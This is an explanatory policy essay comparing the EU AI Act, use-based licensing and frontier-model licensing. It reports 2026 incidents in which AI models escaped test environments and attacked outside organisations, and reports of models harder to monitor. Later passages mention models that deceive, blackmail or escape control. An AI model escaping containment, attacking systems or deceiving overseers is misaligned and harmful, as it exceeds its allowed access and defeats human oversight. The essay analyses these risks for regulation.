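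The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

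The harder cases concern models that acted outside their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google described a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

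OpenAI and Anthropic at first gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

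A Commission spokesperson warned in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

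The Commission can't follow up an incident that nobody has told it about, and developers don't always report incidents when they should. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Researchers made that attack public in September.

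The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify things such as compute use and test results itself.

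### Research and internal use

The summer's incidents all happened during testing, so the Act may not apply to them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Read alone, this would prevent the Commission from acting on anything that happens before release.

Other articles, however, suggest that some duties begin before a model is on the market. Article 52 requires notification as soon as a developer knows that its model will pass the threshold, which can be long before there is anything to sell. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development. The European Commission concludes that some duties apply during development if the developer intends to put the model on the market. It also considers a model to be the same model at every stage of development, so a developer could not easily treat a test version as separate from the product.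 The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run.

Not all lawyers accept this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office may use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. The Act is product legislation, built around products going on the market or into service. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to Stanciuc, however, legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this.

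The Commission's reading seems stronger for a model that its developer plans to sell in Europe, because the duty to notify during training would otherwise make little sense. It is weaker for an experimental model that the developer never meant to release there. Even where the duties apply, the remedies may not work, because the Commission can't withdraw a model that has not entered the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a provider could say it has shut the model down and is now using another. He suggested that regulators spell out what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

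The Act can also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system can count as having put the model on the market once the system goes into service. A model used purely for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer in Paris that used a model with systemic risk only to write its own software would still have to meet the duties under Article 55.

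But a recital helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. The model rules also apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market. A developer that uses an unreleased model only in its California offices could argue that it has not placed the model on that market, and the argument would be harder to rebut if the developer never planned a European release. A law that required a licence for internal use would have to cover unreleased models explicitly, and a European law would still be hard to apply to a model kept outside the EU.

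### How the rules compare with a licence

The table compares the Act with a typical licence for the most capable models.

| Feature | A model licence | The Act's rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | The developer applies with its plan and waits for approval | None; the developer notifies the Commission and can carry on |
| Permission before release | The developer submits evidence and waits for a decision | None; the developer judges the risk itself and, if it has signed the Code, sends in a report |
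| Conditions | The authority can write them into each licence | The same legal duties for all; individual conditions only through requested measures or binding commitments |
| Revocation | The authority takes back the permission | The Commission can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Missing evidence | The model stays off the market | The model can go on sale, and the Commission can demand the evidence and impose a fine |

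The Act comes closest to model licensing in the power to order a model's withdrawal. For a model that runs on its developer's computers, a withdrawal order would have much the same effect in the EU as the loss of a licence. Binding commitments also resemble licence conditions, since the Commission could hold one company to safeguards that the Act does not require of others. But the company must first offer those commitments.

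The gap is widest before release, because the Act has no waiting period like the one that lets the FDA stop a drug trial before it starts. The AI Office may receive a Model Report on the day the model is released to millions of people. If it finds the evidence weak, it has to build a case against a product already in use.

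## The case for licensing uses rather than models

Supporters of licensing uses argue that nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing what it will be used for. A model that writes good advertisements may grade essays unfairly, and an authority that examined only the model could easily miss this. They say permission should depend on the product and its purpose, as it already does for AI medical devices in the United States.

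### Why the purpose matters

Engler's *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) set out the argument while the EU was still debating rules for general-purpose models. One language model might search legal documents, write advertising copy, grade essays or detect toxic speech. Its developer can improve the model in general, but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in each of these jobs. An application may also be wrong however good the model is, such as one that decides which pupils a school expels.

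Engler concludes that the company building the product should do the testing, because it knows how the model will be used. In the hiring example, the software firm can check whether its rankings disadvantage older people who apply for supermarket jobs, a test the model's developer has no particular reason to run.

The firm needs the model itself to test it properly, so Engler would require developers that sell models for high-risk uses to hand them over, along with documentation of their data and training. The firm could then design its own tests, use other models to attack the model, or remove parts of it. Such testing is harder, and sometimes impossible, when the firm can reach the model only through the developer's programming interface, and paying for each use discourages extensive testing. In return, the firm would take full responsibility for the results, so the authority would have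 to deal with only one company.

The AI Act does not go this far, since it only requires the two companies to agree on the information and technical access the firm needs. Another advantage of handing over the model is that the firm's copy would stay the same after testing, whereas a developer can change a model it hosts. But developers would lose control of their most valuable property, and a small firm might not have the skill to find a model's faults even with full access.

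AI agents make it even harder to test a model for every use in advance. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that an authority certifying an agent before release would have to anticipate every tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. It recommends evaluating agents continuously in real use, much as the law governs driving or medical practice. New tools are also a problem for a one-off use licence, because a hiring agent that gains one is no longer quite the product the authority examined.

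The context argument is a convincing reason to test products but a weaker reason not to test models, because some of a model's faults appear in every product built on it.

### Lighter rules or real licences

In February 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an essay called *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. People who agree with that slogan can want very different laws.

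The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, wants lighter rules. It compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but has no special rules for making hammers. a16z would likewise leave developers free to build models and hold anyone who commits fraud with AI liable under existing law. It argues that rules based on the mathematics of training would burden small companies without protecting consumers.

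In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues that a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He argues that if creators were liable anyway, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build such tools. Howard would instead regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. His earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which responds to the model rules proposed by Anderljung and colleagues, also supports disclosure rules, so that people who use a model know enough to use it well.

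Existing law can cover new technology. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patient data. The hammer comparison works well for fraud, where there is a culprit and a victim who will probably notice the loss, but less well for a job applicant ranked low by a biased tool. The applicant may never learn how the ranking worked, and perhaps nobody intended any harm.

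Malgieri and Pasquale start from cases like this. Like a16z, they want the law to focus on uses, but they want companies to get permission before selling a product. When nobody knows whether a product is safe, a16z would allow its sale and hold the company responsible for any harm, while Malgieri and Pasquale would keep it off the market.

### What an applicant would have to prove

Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the provider of a high-risk system would have to show a public authority that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They call this a justification, meaning proof that the system meets an outside norm. An explanation only describes how a system reaches its results, so a provider could explain its system fully and still be refused a licence.

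Most of the norms come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For the job-ranking tool, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Data:** The firm shows that the tool uses only information it needs for choosing a candidate. This excludes religion, sexual orientation and the chance that someone will take maternity leave.
- **Accuracy:** It shows that the input data are correct and that the rankings do identify suitable candidates.
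- **Origin:** It shows that nobody first developed the algorithm for a different purpose, such as a military one, since an algorithm moved to a new setting can bring biases with it.
- **Fairness:** It shows that the tool respects applicants' reasonable expectations and does not exploit their weaker position.
- **Correction:** It shows that applicants can contest a decision and that someone will act on a valid complaint.

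The authority would publish the justification or a summary of it, so that rejected applicants could use it in a complaint or a lawsuit. It could also require audits and periodic renewal, and charge fees to pay for its work, as the FDA does with drug companies.

In one of Malgieri and Pasquale's examples, the decision to grant a licence depends on the purpose. Researchers studied people who had searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease on Bing, and used machine learning to find tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a healthcare provider use this finding for early diagnosis, but refuse a licence to a company that wanted to discriminate against people who may be ill. The software could be identical and equally accurate in both cases, so a test of the model alone would not distinguish the two uses.

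The proposal is vaguer about who would decide. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that the bodies writing Europe's technical standards are not yet equipped to judge civil rights questions, and expect existing institutions to adapt. They leave the detailed grounds for refusal, and the cost of the system, to later work. The lack of detailed grounds is a serious gap, because there is no agreed measure of how fair a hiring tool must be, and an authority can't refuse licences consistently without one.

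The scope is also uncertain. The article mostly discusses high-risk systems but suggests requiring justification for all AI systems, starting with the largest companies. An authority that had to approve every use of AI would almost certainly be overwhelmed.

### Why they would not wait for harm

Malgieri and Pasquale give several reasons not to rely on penalties after the fact. Large companies can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business. Authorities usually have far less money than the companies they supervise, and can't easily see why an opaque system made a decision. Lawsuits take years, during which the product may spread widely, and money can't make up for some injuries.

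They also argue that once many people depend on a product, regulators may hurt them either by banning it or by leaving it on sale. Their examples are Italy's actions in 2023 against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. The evidence that bans hurt users is fairly thin. The news report they cite on distressed Replika users was about changes to the app's erotic role-play, not losing the app to a ban, and ChatGPT returned to Italy within about a month. The general point is still reasonable, because it is easier to refuse permission for a new product than to withdraw one that people rely on in their work or personal lives.

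They would keep fines and lawsuits alongside licences, because a company could promise to meet certain standards and abandon them after getting its licence.

### How the United States licenses AI medical devices

American medical device law shows how a use licence works. A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify, and the type of AI model inside a product does not determine whether it is a medical device. Many low-risk devices are exempt from review, but makers need FDA authorisation before selling most others.

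The FDA authorises AI devices by three routes, which differ in what the maker has to show.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo request | The device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk | The general rules for devices, with any special controls for this type, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
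| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |

For example, in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through its De Novo process. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected more than mild disease in about 87% of the patients who had it, and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with such damage. The maker tested for the error that matters, in the kind of clinic where doctors would use the product, much as the context argument recommends.

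The FDA had authorised 1,614 such devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to the database in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier version of the list and found that 1,195 of its 1,247 devices, or 96%, had come through 510(k), the easiest route.

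The 510(k) route often requires no clinical trial, because the maker only compares its device with an older one. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports a review of 691 cleared devices in which 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Makers later recalled 5.8% of the devices, though this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The other figures suggest that a compulsory licence may not be very demanding.

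About three quarters of the devices listed by the end of 2025 were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found a similar concentration in image-heavy specialties. Use licensing is probably easiest in these specialties, because a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan has a clear purpose, and its maker can compare its answers with experts'.

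Generative AI, which can answer almost any question, fits licensing by use much less well. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses it. The count may be too low, since the FDA compiles its list of AI devices from the wording of public summaries. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages makers to include details in those summaries that would help the agency identify products using large language models, the type of model behind chatbots.

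### Chatbots that claim no medical purpose

People ask general-purpose chatbots for medical advice, and if the maker claims no medical purpose, the chatbot can usually discuss symptoms and treatments without authorisation. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company with a narrow tool for reading scans may therefore need a licence, while a chatbot that answers far more medical questions needs none.

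The most serious weakness of licensing by purpose is that the company that would have to apply for a licence also describes the purpose. It could avoid applying by writing a careful disclaimer, which can be much cheaper than a clinical study.

One answer is to judge a product's purpose by more than its maker's description. The FDA's regulation on intended use already lets the agency infer intent from a product's advertising, its design and how the company distributes it. A chatbot with a special mode for interpreting blood tests might count as a medical device despite its disclaimer. It is less clear that the FDA could classify a chatbot as a device only because its maker knows that patients consult it. Congress has also excluded some software from the definition of a device, including programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

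The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The discussion paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports both criteria but opposes applying them to tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the framework may have little effect on chatbots with disclaimers.

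Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have questioned the FDA's authority over AI that does a doctor's work and warned of confusion between regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products.

The FDA may also be relaxing its requirements for products that do need a licence. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), from the health technology site Yesil Science, reports that the government is letting developers release medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. Patients would then depend on the kind of after-the-fact control that Malgieri and Pasquale consider inadequate.

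A stricter answer would base the rule on foreseeable use. A maker would need a licence if it could expect people to rely on its product for diagnosis or treatment, regardless of its terms of service. The EU has taken some steps in this direction with its draft guidelines on general-purpose chatbots and its new ban on sexual deepfakes.

Medical use of the leading chatbots is certainly foreseeable, but so is their use for legal advice, hiring, teaching and credit decisions. A maker might need a separate licence for each use, and together these would come close to a licence for the whole general-purpose system, which supporters of use licensing wanted to avoid. The maker could instead block medical questions, but many people would then lose helpful information, including people who can't easily see a doctor. People can also look up symptoms in a book or a search engine, neither of which needs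 a licence for this.

A narrower trigger would probably work better. A law could require a licence when a chatbot has features built for medicine, such as access to health records, or when a very large number of people use it for medical advice. Malgieri and Pasquale's threshold of a million people would easily cover the largest chatbots. They criticised the draft AI Act for not requiring advance assessment of ordinary chatbots, and mentioned a case in which a chatbot had encouraged a suicide.

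### Whether use rules burden more people

Another objection is that use rules can harm innovation more than model rules, because only a few companies build frontier models while millions of businesses use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this using the example of HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed bills with the same basic framework.

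HB 1709 would have required companies that develop, distribute or use AI systems, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have covered any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance, healthcare and education. The bill did not require a licence.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the main problem was the definition of a decision, which included small choices leading up to the final one if they could have a material effect on the outcome. They give the example of a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might need an impact assessment just for posting it. An employer who drafted the job description with a language model might need one too.

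They expect that such rules would deter some companies from using AI at all and lead others to leave every decision about AI to senior management. But new general-purpose technologies usually spread best when many people experiment with them.

Their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, so the example would have to be a larger employer. They also predict the burden from the bill's wording rather than measuring what any company spent. Still, the wording seems broad enough to support their main complaint.

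The best answer is that a use rule doesn't have to be this broad or apply to every user. The maker of a medical device applies to the FDA for authorisation, and a clinic that uses the device as sold doesn't need its own. The AI Act also puts most of the obligations on the provider. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that target job advertisements, but its exemption for minor tasks would normally cover polishing a finished job description.

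Texas passed a narrower law, HB 149, in place of HB 1709. The new law took effect in January 2026. For private companies, it mainly bans a few practices, such as developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it does not require an impact assessment for every important decision.

This answer works best for finished products with a stated purpose. It doesn't help a company that turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool, because that company takes on the provider's duties. As more companies adapt general-purpose models themselves, more will be in this position. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use rules may be justified, and think assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer lets AI decide on loans or claims. They object to making use rules the first resort for the most capable models.

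### Harms that no applicant would declare

A use licence can't stop people who would never apply for one. Engler separates the risks of commercial products from "proliferation harms", which arise because a model is easy to get and include non-consensual pornography, harassment and fake news. Engler admits that giving models to more companies would not reduce these harms and would probably make them slightly worse.

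Engler doubted that any rule for models could prevent such misuse, and looked to social media platforms to remove the results. That doubt now seems too pessimistic for models that stay on their developers' computers, because a developer can block harmful requests and close accounts. It is more plausible for open-weight models, which users can modify.

Rules on use also can't do much about dangers that arise in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a user usually can't detect that a model has learned to deceive people, and may be the person it deceives or blackmails. The supermarket's hiring tool could pass every test of fairness and accuracy while running on such a model, and the authority that licensed the tool would have had no reason to check for deception.

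## The case for licensing model development and release

Supporters of model licences worry that a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid, carry over into every product built on it. They want an authority to check the most capable models before release, and some would also require permission before training.

### Why the check would come before release

Anderljung and colleagues set out the argument in detail in 2023. Contributors to their paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would need such licences themselves. The contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

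The argument begins with capabilities that are dangerous whatever the product is used for, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving people to escape their control. An authority that licensed only the hiring tool, or a tutoring app built on the same model, would have little reason to look for these capabilities.

The companies that build on a model are also badly placed to find such abilities, which its developer may have missed. Models improve fairly smoothly overall as they grow, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but it is clearer that people keep discovering abilities after release. For example, users found that models solve harder problems if told to reason step by step. If the software firm behind the hiring tool found a dangerous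 ability, it could filter its own product, but it couldn't remove the ability from the model that everyone else uses. The developer's safeguards may not hold either, since users have repeatedly found ways around them.

Finally, release may be irreversible. Running a leading model is far cheaper than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Competitors can also catch up quickly. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their examples may not be typical and that some are harmless. Still, if a dangerous model can spread this fast, a check after release may come too late.

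This last step is most convincing for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model's parameters once others have downloaded them. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, though that does not undo a cyberattack that has already happened. An authority could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before a developer publishes a model's parameters than before it offers a chatbot.

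None of this shows that the developer should need permission. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should also test models before release, but they judge the results themselves. The argument for having an outside body decide is mostly about incentives. *Certified Safe* points out that developers collect most of the rewards while large-scale risks fall on everyone, and that competition encourages cutting corners on safety. It cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. A licence requirement would make the developer wait when evidence is missing.

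Anderljung and colleagues think licences are justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time could be excessive.

It is debatable whether today's models meet this condition. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during testing. These incidents did not cause large-scale harm, but they make the risk of it easier to take seriously. It is harder to say that other regulation has failed. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for AI models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

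### Why a release licence may come too late

A licence that applies only at release does not address harm that a model may cause before then. Such harm is possible mainly because someone could steal or leak the model, or because the developer's own staff may already be using it.

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has nearly everything the developer paid for, whether or not the developer meant to release it. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of such files on five levels. The third level would probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, but not the most capable states. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached that level.

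People with legitimate access to a model can leak it without a break-in. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that the company had not released publicly. LLaMA also spread this way. Neither model was especially dangerous, but a more dangerous one could leak too.

Anderljung and colleagues compare training a frontier model with flying experimental aircraft and holding dangerous pathogens. The United States already controls both activities before anyone sells a product. A prototype can crash during a research flight, and a pathogen can escape from a laboratory by accident.

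The pathogen comparison explains why a developer should secure a dangerous model as soon as it exists. It is a weaker argument for requiring permission before training, because inspectors know what anthrax does, whereas the authority can only forecast what a model will be able to do once trained.

The other reason to act before release is that a model can have large effects inside the company that built it. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

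They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

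Even the lower figures matter for licensing. If developers use unreleased models to build the next ones, a model may help create a more capable successor before either needs a release licence. If an authority reviewed models only when developers applied to release them, the successor might be the first of the two it saw.

The assessment also shows the limits of voluntary scrutiny. METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation and did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. The researchers had seen that evidence, so the redactions mainly limited what the public could check. A licensing authority might have to keep the same secrets, but it could require every developer to give it access, even unwilling ones.

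In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Without a licence or similar rule, the company decides whether its models have crossed such a threshold.

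A developer needs good security against theft before the training run produces anything worth stealing. To control internal use, an authority would have to examine the model after training, before staff rely on it for important work. A law could impose both the security rules and the inspections without requiring a licence to begin training. Requiring one would still have a practical advantage, because the authority would learn of the project in time and could insist on security while the developer still needed its permission.

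### What a developer would have to show

*Certified Safe* offers the most detailed design, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It describes a new federal agency, perhaps within the Department of Energy, whose approval developers would need at a series of stages.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
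| Planning | The training compute it expects to use | Whether the project needs approval; most below 10²⁶ operations do not |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a timetable, forecasts of its capabilities, and its safety and security measures | Whether the forecasts are reasonable and the measures are in place |
| During training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for testing the finished model | Whether training can continue, and what the finished model must achieve |
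| Before deployment | The finished model, its test results, and an argument that it meets each requirement | Whether to allow deployment, and under what conditions |
| After deployment | Repeated tests, incident reports and access for inspectors | Whether to suspend or revoke approval |

Before there is a model to test, the agency would rely largely on the developer's forecasts. The developer would have to predict the model's performance at several points during training, with a margin for error. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, the agency could require better security or stop the run. It might do this if, for example, a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in existence and was still improving fast. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too low would risk a pause in training and forecasting too high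 would mean paying for safeguards they didn't need.

The agency would then write specific requirements for the finished model. In aviation, for instance, an airliner's emergency lights must have enough power for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Similarly, a model that could browse the internet by itself might have to obey websites' instructions about which pages automated programs may visit.

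The agency would have full access to the model and could repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, ideally without saying in advance which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. The developer would also need approval to deploy the model inside the company, though a model meant only for trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias than a public chatbot.

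*Certified Safe* does not list the requirements, which is its largest gap. Engineers know roughly how long passengers need to leave an aircraft, but there is no equivalent number for the risk that people lose control of a model. The design would also need good tests for each requirement.

Aviation's safety record is good but not perfect. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. However, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the agency about a flight control system involved in both crashes. An AI authority that relied on developers' tests could be misled in the same way.

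Belfield proposes a more gradual path in a paper first published online in 2025. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became riskier, developers would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case" like those for nuclear power plants. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Eventually, regulators could require approval before training, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

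Release would require separate approval. After independent tests, regulators could authorise the model or ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. To find developers that skip the process, auditors would check how large data centres use their chips. Governments could also require compliance for access to large numbers of advanced chips.

The gradual path gives an authority time to learn before it has to refuse anyone, but the approval requirement might begin only after the models that most needed it already exist, especially if AI research is accelerating.

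Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe separate permissions for training a model, publishing its parameters and offering access to it through a programming interface. A developer might then be allowed to sell access to a model but not to publish it. They compare the process with nuclear power, where a company has needed one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it.

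An authority deciding on release would have more choices than yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues suggest four outcomes:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the model needs no additional restrictions. Their example is a chatbot that can answer simple biology questions.
- If tests find no severe risk but leave considerable doubt, the developer can release the model with extra restrictions and careful monitoring, for perhaps 12 months.
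- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer needs strong safeguards, such as checking customers' identities. A model that helps to design vaccines, but could also help a pathogen escape them, might belong here.
- If a severe risk remains despite the safeguards, the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

The second outcome is more lenient than the use licence that Malgieri and Pasquale propose, because it would allow some models on the market despite real doubt. This may be unavoidable, since nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do. But it means a model licence would not guarantee safety, and the protection it gave would depend heavily on how much doubt the authority accepted.

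### Whether ordinary research would need permission

The main proposals for development licences would not require a student to get a government permit to train a small model. This weakens the common objection that licensing would bring ordinary AI research to a halt.

Under *Certified Safe*, a project below 10²⁶ operations would normally only have to report its planned compute. Belfield would not require developers to report smaller runs, but he would still have those models tested before release. University researchers could keep developing new algorithms, studying existing models and training most models of their own. Large developers could also run small experiments without asking permission.

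The delay for a frontier developer could be shorter than the review itself. Under *Certified Safe*, the agency and the developer would plan the final tests during training, which usually takes months anyway. The developer could also submit results as they came in.

The objection is stronger for large developers. In 2024, when both proposals were written, no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations, and Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. Developers now release new models every few months. Unless the authority raised the threshold as computing became cheaper, the threshold would also cover more companies over time. A small office with a long queue of applications could then delay a lot of research, even if the law was not meant to.

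Licensing could also hinder safety research. Anderljung and colleagues worry that badly designed rules would burden work on making AI reliable, and so worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve. Some of this work needs the most capable models, and a developer that wanted to retrain one to fix a fault might have to repeat many of its tests. A sensible law would probably exempt contained experiments and urgent fixes but require developers to report them. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

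Mark and Scher discuss a different proposal, which would restrict research itself by letting the government classify dangerous AI findings, much as the United States classified nuclear research after the Second World War. They reason that better algorithms, like more chips, can make AI more dangerous. Classification could stop an academic from publishing a paper, which a licence for large training runs would not do. But if researchers find ways to build dangerous models with much less computing power, a licence based on compute will not cover those models, and pressure to control research may grow.

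### From the 2023 hearings to the bills of 2026

Model licensing had prominent support in Washington in 2023. In April, Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, told a Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime. He wanted guarantees of security before companies deployed powerful models, and limits on sharing the largest ones freely.

At a congressional hearing in May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress at the same hearing to regulate particular uses instead of the technology. In written answers afterwards, Altman again supported licensing, comparing it with the rules for other high-risk industries.

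In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would have created an independent licensing body. Developers of both advanced general-purpose models and AI for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have needed licences. According to *Certified Safe*, applicants would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report harmful incidents. The body could also have audited them.

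Altman had changed his position by May 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a hearing about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval for AI, he said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and Altman did not reject all regulation, but his answer is hard to reconcile with the agency he had proposed two years earlier. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI faced stronger competition, including from Chinese developers.

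Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over information such as code and model parameters on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

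The bill came close to a licence, but it did not clearly make deployment depend on passing the tests, which is an essential part of one. It only clearly required developers to take part in the programme. The Department would have used what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing.

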